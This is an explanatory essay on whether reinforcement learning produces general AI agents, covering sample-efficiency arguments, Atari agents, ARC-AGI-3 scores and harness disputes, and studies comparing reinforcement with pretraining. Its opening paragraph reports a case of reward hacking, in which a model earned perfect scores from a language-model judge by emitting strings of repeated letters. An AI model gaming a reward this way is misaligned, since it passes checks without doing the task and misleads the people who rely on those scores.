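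Rewarding each step would supply more information, but someone has to judge the steps. Laboratories have tried using other language models as judges, and Karpathy described a case in which the trained model's scores suddenly became perfect. Its answers began sensibly and then turned into strings of repeated letters, which the judge rated as excellent. Researchers can train the judge to reject that nonsense, but the model may then produce another kind that scores well.

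### Replies to the efficiency argument

Ord himself pointed out several weaknesses. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may fall short of them in either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the amount of information per attempt. A bit of information about whether the task succeeded is also nearly always useful, while much of the information in pretraining concerns details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

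Ord's estimate for pretraining is uncertain too. He checked it by dividing GPT-4's storage capacity by the number of tokens it trained on, which gave about 3 bits per token. Patel did a similar calculation for a version of Llama 3 and got 0.07 bits, about 40 times less. With Patel's figure, pretraining would still come out ahead by a factor of about 700 for 10,000-token attempts, compared with 30,000 using Ord's figures.

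*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author labels it speculative, uses this difference in usefulness to explain why reinforcement learning can work so quickly. Ord's argument implies that it should be slow, but strong gains often appear within ten training steps, which would be next to nothing in pretraining. The post proposes that the few bits from reinforcement all concern the task, whereas the far more numerous bits in pretraining mostly concern other things, so the useful ones are hard to pick out. The best evidence for this is that a model trained to imitate its own successful answers improves less than it does with reinforcement, even though it receives information at every token, as in pretraining.

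According to the post, reinforcement learning can move a model only a short way from where it starts, so it works when pretraining has left the model close to the required skill. A network with random weights starts far from every skill, which is why Atari agents needed so much play. The post exaggerates the amount, giving millions of hours for simple Atari games when a standard run lasts less than a thousand, but its explanation of the difference doesn't depend on the number.

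Ord also argued that further gains from reinforcement would require much more compute. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement. Such increases were practical for early models because they started with almost none. Once reinforcement uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. A chart from the company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this level of reinforcement in July 2025. Ord thought other laboratories might get one more jump from a tenfold increase, after which further gains would require large increases in total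 training compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data are too thin for such a forecast. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the slopes rest on a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one much smaller-scale comparison, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, for the same increase in computing. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient in 2024, when it was a tiny part of the total, so its early charts may show an inefficient version of the method. Epoch AI still agreed with Ord that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to a better score.

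Models have continued to improve since Ord's forecast, but this doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, because laboratories rarely publish how much computing they use for reinforcement learning or how much of the improvement comes from it.

### From inefficient to not general

Deep RL's inefficiency would stop it from producing general agents only if nobody could afford the training. For games, DeepMind and OpenAI could afford it. They paid for thousands of years of play, and their agents became superhuman. Pretraining is also far less efficient than human learning, but developers paid for it too, and it produced the most general AI systems built so far.

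In 2018 Irpan considered ignoring sample efficiency altogether. He accepted that this made sense where experience is easy to generate, as in games, but thought most real-world settings were not like that. He thought faster hardware would help, and so would using reinforcement learning only as a final stage after some other kind of training. He named the original AlphaGo as a model for this approach, which is close to what language model developers now do.

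His point about real-world settings still holds. A robot that learns by dropping objects has to wait for each one to fall. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman on training models to run month-long projects, where a single success or failure provides one bit of learning per month. A laboratory can run a thousand such projects at once, but only if it can simulate them and check the results automatically. Inefficiency is therefore a reason to expect fast progress in mathematics and programming and slow progress where feedback is hard to get, but a much weaker reason to expect progress to stop.

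Karpathy called reinforcement learning terrible but did not reach the sceptics' conclusion. He put general AI about a decade away and described the remaining problems as difficult but tractable.

Ord gave a different reason why inefficient learning might keep models narrow, one that applies even if developers can pay for the extra training. He argued that a model that receives very little information can still become extremely good at the tasks it trains on, but will learn less about everything else. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that their own developers had not known about, and he expected fewer such surprises from models that improve mainly through reinforcement learning. He offered this as a hypothesis.

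## Narrowness: one agent for one game, and transfer to new tasks

An agent is narrow when its skill at the task it trained on doesn't carry over to different tasks. The sceptics first made this complaint about game agents, and Ord's hypothesis about language models is a recent version of it. Narrowness is different from brittleness. A Pong agent is brittle if it loses when the opponent's paddle stops moving, and narrow if it starts Breakout as a beginner, even though both games consist of hitting a ball with a paddle.

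A general algorithm, such as DQN or AlphaZero, can learn many games, but it trains a new network from random weights for each one. A general agent would be a single trained network that can do many tasks and use what it has learned on new ones.

### Agent57, a general algorithm

DQN fell well short of human scores on some Atari games. DeepMind closed that gap five years later, when *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) described the first deep RL agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Earlier agents often had higher averages because they did very well on most games, but they failed on a few. MuZero, a descendant of AlphaZero, for example, averaged about 5,700% of the human score but did no better than random play on Venture.

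The last few games were hard for different reasons. The first points in Montezuma's Revenge come so late that an agent has to explore without any reward to guide it. In Skiing, the only reward comes at the end of the run and includes a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the agent has to link its final time to turns it took much earlier.

Agent57 deals with both by training a family of 32 policies for each game. Some earn an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, while others are rewarded only for points and give more weight to those that come much later. A controller uses the policies that have recently scored well more often, so the balance between exploring and scoring adjusts to each game without an engineer tuning it.

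This made the algorithm more general, but each copy of Agent57 still learned only one game. The algorithm passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames. It needed 78 billion for Skiing, about 41 years of play at normal speed, and the copy trained on that game could not use the experience to play Pong.

### Early attempts at one network for many games

The obvious way to reuse a trained network is to fine-tune it, that is, to continue its training on the new game. But fine-tuning overwrites the old skill, so a network that moves from Pong to Boxing may forget how to play Pong. To avoid this, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained one network, or column, on a first game and then froze its weights. For the next game they added a column with random weights that also received signals from each layer of the frozen one. The new column could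 learn to use those signals or ignore them. Every later game got its own column, connected to all the earlier ones.

The researchers used Pong, River Raid and Seaquest as the earlier games and tested new columns on 12 others. They measured each column's average score during training as a percentage of a fresh network's, so a result above 100% could mean faster learning, better play or both. The median result was 112% after one earlier game and 116% after three. The earlier games helped on eight of the 12 new ones and hurt on two. Ordinary fine-tuning had a median of 110% and helped on five.

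Transfer was much stronger between versions of the same game. When the new task was an altered Pong, such as one with the screen flipped or the background recoloured, the median with one earlier column was 169%. Even then, a network moved to mirror-image Pong could reuse what it had learned about seeing the ball but had to relearn most of how to respond to it.

A 16% gain from practice on three games is small. The network also grew with every game, and someone had to identify the current game so that the network used the right column.

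Six years later, in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues at Google (2022) trained one fixed network on 41 Atari games. The network was a transformer, the type behind modern language models. It learned from recordings of about 4.1 billion moves by DQN agents, taken from every stage of their training, and did not play while it learned. It learned to predict the items in each recording in order, including the total reward still to come and the agent's next action.

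Most of the recorded play was poor, so simply imitating it would have produced a poor player. The researchers instead had the network choose a future score that was high but plausible for the current screen, then take an action that was likely given that score.

The resulting network averaged 126% of the human score across the 41 games, leaving out the best and worst quarters of scores. The recordings it learned from averaged 101%. Networks that specialized in a single game still did better.

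Lee and colleagues tested transfer by holding back five games, including Pong and Space Invaders, and then fine-tuning the network on about a million recorded moves from each, roughly 18 hours of play. Every method they pretrained on the other 41 games beat a network trained from random weights on the same recordings. However, the recordings came from agents that had already been learning the new game, so the network did not have to discover anything by playing. Lee and colleagues left open whether it could play a new game with no further training, known as zero-shot transfer.

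DeepMind's Gato, also from 2022, covered a wider range of tasks. A single transformer learned to play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a robot arm. Lee and colleagues pointed out that Gato learned only from near-expert examples and needed a recording of an expert as a prompt when playing.

Both of these networks learned from recordings of other players, much as a language model learns from text, rather than by trial and error. When Lee and colleagues trained one network on all 41 games by ordinary deep RL, its median score was 68% of the human score. They concluded that it was hard to learn from so many games at once by trial and error, which is close to what the sceptics had said.

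### ARC-AGI-3, a test with unfamiliar games

Marcus wanted knowledge to accumulate, so that a system that had learned some games would be better at the next one. Progressive networks met this standard only slightly. The closest test of current models is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of original games without instructions, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The AI researcher François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, created the first ARC test in 2019 in response to claims of superhuman AI in games like Go. He thought such programs could succeed by memorizing, and proposed measuring how efficiently a system picks up new skills.

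Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use at most five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. A language model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but it has to find out by experiment what the keys do and what winning involves. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the ideas from earlier ones.

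The designers tried to make prior knowledge as useless as possible. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go", and rely only on very basic ideas, for instance that objects persist when covered, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. To check that two games were different, the designers tested whether one short program could solve both. They also checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first.

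Ten members of the public tried each game without practice, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

min(1.15, h / a)²

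where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a typical good human result. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 0.1², or 1%. Testing stops when a model has used five times the human number, so a model that only just finishes a level gets 4%. Later levels carry more weight, and a model that does not finish a game cannot get full marks for it. Thinking is free, since only actions that affect the game count.

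At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. An agent that solves only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as the human, earns 6.7% for that game. Doing that in 4 of the 55 games in the test set would give an average of about 0.5%, so the best models of March 2026 were barely getting past the tutorial levels.

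Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September score and a second score of 99.9% for the same model.

### Two scores for the same model

The two scores come from different harnesses, which are the code that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls them the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down after each move and loses its private reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, it keeps that reasoning from move to move, and the software condenses the conversation when it grows too long. The Provider Adapter relies on features that the model's developer designed.

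OpenAI had drawn attention to the difference in July. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve open problems in mathematics but had done surprisingly badly on the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of switching on retained reasoning and condensing. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

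ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. A model with reasoning effort set to "none" should have little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably comes from keeping a fuller record of the game.

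A sceptic might suspect that a model scores well because people built the strategy into its adapter, and this is true of some harnesses. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, because the researchers' ideas about how to play suited some games but not others. For this reason, the foundation at first kept all such results off its official leaderboard.

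The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about the games. It gives the model a better memory, which in this respect makes the test more like the one people took in calibration, since they could use their own memories. ARC Prize still has reason to value the Standard harness, because deciding what to write down is part of the skill it wants to measure. The Standard harness is also the only fair basis for comparing companies. The widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol used scores from different harnesses. On the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

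Harnesses can also give away part of what a player is supposed to find out. In the experiments in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), each agent read beforehand that later levels usually extend earlier ones and that every attempt starts from the same state, which saves some exploring. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims its own figure of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which has 30.16% on the leaderboard. The higher score would mean little if it came from the public games, because the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. At the end of October 2026, the news site EconoTimes still gave the September figures for Astra.

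### Astra and Marcus's test

Astra needed less practice than people to learn the games. On the adapter at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. Earlier in the year, it had written that machines were still far from the kind of efficient adaptation that produces major innovations.

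Astra's notes suggest that it did this by recording objects, coordinates and rules in a compact shorthand, which it made up for each game, and using them to plan several moves ahead. With a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote small programs to solve the games. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. GPT-5.4 similarly used Python to write Brainfuck.

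These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems learn only specific contingencies. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people is using something it learned elsewhere. But ARC-AGI-3 does not measure quite what Marcus asked for, because it does not test whether playing the first 20 games would make a model better at the twenty-first. The model accumulates knowledge from level to level within a game, but its notes last for only one game, and the designers made the games as different from each other as they could.

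Training may also have covered similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not the companies intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour numbers in its reasoning without being given their meaning. A laboratory can generate puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them. To make this harder, the foundation designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to be unlike the public ones, but ARC Prize's account of Astra's results does not cover how OpenAI trained the model.

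The games are also much simpler than most things people learn. Their rules never change, chance plays no part, and each has a definite end. ARC Prize mentions these limits and says it is not claiming Astra is a general AI. Marcus's example, a first-person shooter, would add fast movement and a three-dimensional world.

The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Sample inefficiency has disappeared here when measured in actions, but a model can do a large amount of computing between actions.

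### Familiar games, and knowing without doing

Several studies have found that language models can describe how to play a game but don't act on that knowledge, even though their training text contains a lot about famous games. *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) mentions two studies from 2024 that tested language models on Atari games and simple grid worlds and attributed much of the weak play to this gap. In one of them, the leading models of the time often barely beat an opponent that played noughts and crosses at random.

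Schmied and colleagues measured the gap between knowing what to do and doing it in a simpler game. A model faces a row of buttons, each of which pays out a different amount on average, and has 50 tries to earn as much as it can. Good play means trying every button often enough to find the best one. Gemma 2, an open model from Google, correctly described what to do in 87% of cases. But in 64% of those cases, it then pressed the button that had paid best so far when the correct strategy called for a different one. With ten buttons, the two larger versions of the model tried only about six or seven.

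The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using the game's own rewards. The models explored more and acted on their reasoning more often, though they still explored too little. These were small and medium-sized models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about Astra, which had to explore well to achieve its results. They are still evidence that a model can learn about a game from text and need reinforcement learning to play it well.

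Newer models have finished long commercial games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a role-playing game that takes people dozens of hours. Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has also beaten it, using a harness that supplied screenshots. But people have written complete guides to *Pokémon*, so beating it is weaker evidence of transfer than beating a game that nobody has written about.

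### Breadth outside games

The sceptics cared about games mainly as a sign of what AI could do elsewhere. A widely used measure of that is the time horizon published by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long a set of tasks, mostly in software, takes skilled people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

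METR states that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. A correction in March 2026 had already lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. A model that succeeds 50% of the time is also far from dependable. Because most of the tasks involve software, a long horizon shows that models can do long software tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of what they can do in law or nursing.

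OpenAI's GDPval test is broader, comparing models' work with that of professionals in dozens of occupations. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra, so how well Astra does ordinary office work is less clear than how well it plays games.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, published in March 2026, gave a reason to expect reasoning models to do well in some fields and not others. It argued that they can automate work only where the pretrained model already knows enough about the field and something can check its answers exactly, as in programming. On this view a reasoning model is still tied to what it trained on, though that means kinds of reasoning instead of particular questions, and each new field needs its own data and checkers. The foundation points out that people can reason about subjects they know little about. Astra's performance six months later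 counts against the strong version of the foundation's claim about models, because the private games were meant to need no specialist knowledge.

### Whether deep RL can give general agents

For agents that start from random weights, the sceptics' forecast has held up well. Agent57 showed that deep RL could master every game in the Atari set, but it trained a separate agent for each of the 57 games. Learning several games in sequence gave modest gains, and the strongest early multi-game networks learned from recordings instead of their own trial and error. These results don't rule out a general agent emerging from scratch, given enough variety in training. Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun levels suggest how variety might help, but a decade of work on Atari has not produced such an agent.

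Irpan's hope that training on a wide enough range of tasks would yield reusable skills has largely come true for language models trained with reinforcement learning. Astra handles mathematics, programming and games that its developers had not seen, and it learns the games in fewer moves than most people. So the third step of the sceptical argument is wrong if it means that no system trained with deep RL will transfer what it knows to new tasks. Kurenkov's version, that reinforcement learning from a blank slate won't produce such transfer, still holds. He proposed prior knowledge as the remedy in 2018, and every system that now transfers well has had it.

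Marcus's requirement that learning should accumulate is still partly unmet. A person who has played 50 games brings something from each to the next, but Astra's weights don't change as it plays. It starts its fiftieth ARC game with the same knowledge as its first unless a harness saves notes between games or OpenAI trains it again.

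## Whether generality came from reinforcement or from pretraining

The systems that transfer well today went through both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so their success alone can't show which made them general. The answer affects the third step of the sceptical argument, that the fault lies in deep RL itself. If pretraining supplied the generality, the critics were right about deep RL from random weights and only failed to foresee that developers would add pretraining. If reinforcement learning supplied much of it, they also misjudged deep RL.

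### What the critics said was missing

In 2016 the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman published *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a professional tester, despite having played hundreds of times as long. Lake and colleagues added that a person who has learned Frostbite can immediately switch to a new aim, such as getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over, while DQN would have to train again.

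Lake and colleagues thought people could do this because people come to a new game with a rough understanding of how objects move and what other agents want, and because they build models of what causes what. The researchers cared more that a learner has this understanding before the new task begins, and did not insist that people are born with it.

Marcus put more weight on what is innate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that even AlphaZero was not a true blank slate, because DeepMind had built in a search through possible moves. He wanted engineers to build in much more, including ways to represent objects, places, causes and rules that apply to any value of a variable. A network that could represent such rules would have handled the odd numbers on which the small networks he trained in 1997 failed.

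For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley measured how much people rely on what they already know. They wrote a simple platform game and recruited people online to play it. Some got a version with the same structure but different textures, so that things no longer looked like what they were, and they took about twice as long to finish. A deep RL agent needed about as much practice on one version as on the other, since it started with no knowledge of what a ladder looks like. When the researchers removed more of the clues, people's time rose from about two minutes to over twenty. The most important clues were very general, such as the presence of distinct objects and the fact that things that look alike behave alike.

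So part of the gap between people and game agents was in knowledge rather than the ability to learn, which supports Kurenkov's complaint.

Irpan made a similar point from an engineer's perspective. A reinforcement learning algorithm that has to work on any task can't take advantage of what real tasks have in common. He cited the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel, who liked to say that agents need to solve only the tasks we expect to meet in the real world. A good prior, meaning knowledge or expectations an agent has before it starts learning a task, would speed up learning on those tasks and slow it down on unrealistic ones, which Irpan thought was a fair trade.

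He expected such a prior to be very hard to design. His best hope was metalearning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. For example, an engineer might train an agent to navigate in general, then adapt it to a particular warehouse. He also called transfer between tasks "absolutely the future".

### How the proposals compare with what worked

Irpan's idea of saving reinforcement for the final stage of training has worked well for language models. He was wrong about how hard it would be to get the prior, though, because nobody had to design it. A network trained to predict text learned a prior that covered far more than navigation, without the practice on related tasks that metalearning uses.

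Pretraining on text gave models roughly what Lake and colleagues had asked for, though they had not proposed that method. Text contains a great deal about falling objects and about what people want, and a pretrained model has absorbed some of it before it sees a new task. A language model can also be given a new goal in a sentence, so it doesn't need retraining to aim for a score near 300 points, although it may still play badly. It is less clear whether these models understand cause and effect in anything like the way a person does. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover what the keys do, suggest that at least the strongest models can work out simple causes quickly.

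Marcus's proposal is least accurate about how the networks are built, since developers did not put rules for objects or variables into them. It is more accurate about complete systems, such as GPT-5.4 writing Python programs to solve Brainfuck problems.

These comparisons show that prior knowledge was part of a recipe that worked. They don't show how much of the work it did.

### Yao's case for priors and reasoning

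Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his influential 2025 essay *The Second Half* that "RL finally generalizes", and he credited most of the change to language pretraining and reasoning.

Yao divides a reinforcement learning problem into the algorithm, the environment in which the agent acts, and the prior knowledge the agent starts with. For decades researchers worked mainly on algorithms. OpenAI then concentrated on environments, and hoped to turn the whole internet into a game through its Universe and World of Bits projects. It succeeded with Dota 2 and robot hands, but it never came close to an agent that could use a computer or the web, and agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao thinks the missing piece was prior knowledge, which researchers found only after GPT-2 or GPT-3, by a method unrelated to reinforcement learning.

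Yao knew from his own work that pretraining alone did not solve the problem. In 2019 he built CALM, an agent for playing text adventure games, by training GPT-2 further with imitation and reinforcement. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not help with new ones. A person does much better on the first attempt at a new game. Yao concluded that people generalize because they can think before they act. A player might reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that one may be in a locked chest, and only then choose a command.

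Yao therefore treats thinking as a type of action that changes nothing in the outside world. In classical theory this should make learning hopeless. If one of two boxes contains a million dollars and you pick one at random, you can expect half a million on average. If someone adds an endless row of empty boxes, you can expect nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, because there are endlessly many and none earns a reward directly. An agent with random weights would get lost among them. Yao answers that pretraining has exposed the model to a vast number of such boxes, which gives it some ability to pick the ones that lead towards the money. He admits that he can't fully explain why this works.

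The essay is a participant's history and contains no controlled experiments. Models became much larger between GPT-2 and OpenAI's o1, and their training text probably included more mathematics and code, so reasoning was not the only thing that changed. R1-Zero also learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which therefore deserves some of the credit even if Yao is right.

Yao also noticed a weakness in agents that supports Marcus. A software engineer gets better at repairing a company's code as she becomes familiar with it, but an agent can repair many faults in the same code without getting to know it any better. Yao blamed this partly on tests that present every task separately, which give researchers little reason to work on long-term memory.

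### What a model can solve in hundreds of attempts

One way to separate the two causes is to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. The usual comparison gives each model one attempt at every problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave them many attempts and counted a problem as solved if at least one succeeded. Researchers call the share of problems solved in this way pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of solving it in k attempts is

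1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Reinforcement can make a model far more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and after reinforcement it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

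Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models trained with reinforcement did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more than its trained version within 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score with 256 attempts fell steadily.

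Luck can inflate such scores. Random guessing on an AIME problem would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school problems, the starting model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On the 2024 AIME it had done so for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. The programming results showed the same pattern, and they are harder to get by luck because a program has to pass every test.

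They concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, but does not teach it new reasoning. By contrast, a model gained new ability by imitating the written solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and could then solve more problems than before, however many attempts it was allowed.

If Yue and colleagues are right, most of what looks general in these models came from pretraining. Their result fits the earlier experiment in which practice on one mathematics problem roughly doubled a small model's accuracy on 500 others. As they pointed out themselves, the comparison with game agents is odd. DQN and AlphaZero found strategies that nobody had shown them, and people expected reinforcement learning to do the same for language models. But those agents stayed narrow, whereas language models were already broad before reinforcement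 began.

But someone who asks a question usually wants one answer and can't check 256 of them. A model that is right on the first attempt is much more useful to that person than one that would be right eventually, and for their purposes it is more capable. Yue and colleagues used pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do, and did not present it as a measure of usefulness. They also left open whether much more reinforcement would take a model past its starting point. Laboratories have since used far more reinforcement than the study did.

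### Combining old skills into new ones

Reinforcement on problems that a model could already solve can't show that the model has learned much. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that this explained the result, so they invented a task that no model could have seen in pretraining.

The experiment used 25 small functions that change a piece of text, each with a meaningless name. For example, func_16 removes repeated letters, so it turns "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts each letter inside angled quotation marks. The task was to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another. Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 gives «a»«b».

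A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned what each function does by imitating correct answers. The researchers then hid the definitions and trained the model by reinforcement on pairs of functions, rewarding only a correct final answer. They tested it on functions left out of the reinforcement stage. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions in a row, which were longer than any in that stage, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four.

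Both the reward and the paired problems were necessary. A model trained on the same pairs by imitating its own correct answers never got above 2.6% on problems with three functions. Reinforcement on single functions also left the model close to zero on the longer problems. Before reinforcement, the model's most common mistake on these problems was to ignore that several functions were involved, and that mistake disappeared after training on pairs.

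Yuan and colleagues then repeated the comparison, giving the models many attempts at each problem. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, just as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems the gap widened. With five functions in a row, the trained model was 4 points ahead after one attempt and about 25 points ahead after 1,024. On these problems, the trained model had learned something that its earlier version couldn't easily produce.

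The skill of combining steps also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player must reach a target number using given numbers. A model that knew the basics of Countdown, but had practised combining steps only on text functions, solved 35% of three-number problems, compared with 17% without that practice. A model with the same practice but without the basics of Countdown failed completely.

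This bears on one of the oldest complaints about neural networks. In tests Ngo described in 2018, networks that had learned commands such as "jump around left twice" failed on longer commands built by the same rules. Yuan and colleagues' model did much better on longer problems, but its accuracy kept falling with every added function and was around 2% with six. The task is also artificial, as they acknowledge, and real subjects seldom divide neatly into basic skills.

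### How much pretraining reinforcement needs

Researchers can't find out exactly what a commercial language model was pretrained on, so they can't tell whether a skill is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch at Carnegie Mellon University on problems they generated themselves. (Xiang Yue did not take part in the earlier study by Yue and colleagues.) The researchers pretrained each 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. They could choose the number of steps in each problem and its subject, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

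In the first experiment, the models saw problems with 2 to 10 steps during pretraining. On problems of that length, reinforcement on any range of problems improved scores with one attempt but not with 128. On longer problems, reinforcement did improve scores with 128 attempts, provided that the practice problems were slightly beyond what the model had mastered, at 11 to 14 steps. Practice on much harder problems, with 17 to 20 steps, was less useful.

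The second experiment tested whether a skill could spread to a new subject. In pretraining, the models saw problems with up to 20 steps about subject A but only two-step problems about subject B, and the researchers varied how many of the two-step problems they included. They then used reinforcement to train the models on problems of every length about both subjects. When subject B had made up none of the pretraining data or only 0.1% of it, reinforcement did not work on that subject, even though half of the practice problems were about it. When it had made up 1%, the models learned to solve problems about it with as many as 20 steps.

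One likely reason is that reinforcement works only if some attempts succeed. R1-Zero learned nothing from a problem when all 16 of its attempts failed, and a model that has never encountered a subject will fail nearly every time. A small amount of pretraining on easy examples makes some attempts succeed, and reinforcement can then build on those successes.

The 1% figure probably doesn't apply to real language models. It amounts to about 100 million tokens here, but 1% of Llama 3's training text would be 150 billion tokens, and very few subjects can take up that much of the web. The amount a model needs may also depend on its size and on how closely the new subject resembles others. A child who can add up zoo animals doesn't need lessons in adding up teachers, but the child already knows what a teacher is, while these small models had read only arithmetic problems.

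Zhang and colleagues used their results to reconcile the two sides. They argued that Yue and colleagues had tested models on mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so reinforcement could only make the models more reliable, while Yuan and colleagues had chosen a task with room for improvement. In their view, reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities a limited distance beyond what it learned in pretraining, but it needs some existing ability to build on. They also cited evidence that the text a model is trained on just before reinforcement makes a large difference. Reinforcement had worked much better on Alibaba's Qwen models than on Meta's Llama models until other researchers gave the Llama models extra training on worked reasoning.

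### Reinforcement at different points in pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) proposed a different explanation for the results of Yue and colleagues. Laboratories usually train a model to imitate worked solutions between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the Harvard group suspected that this middle stage limited the model.

Researchers pretrained a model with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and trained each copy in several ways. On school word problems, reinforcement after imitation raised the single-attempt score but slightly lowered the score with 32 attempts. Reinforcement applied directly to the pretrained copies raised both. Imitation reduced scores on tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement left them almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that a model that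 has already seen solutions to the practice questions gains little from looking for others.

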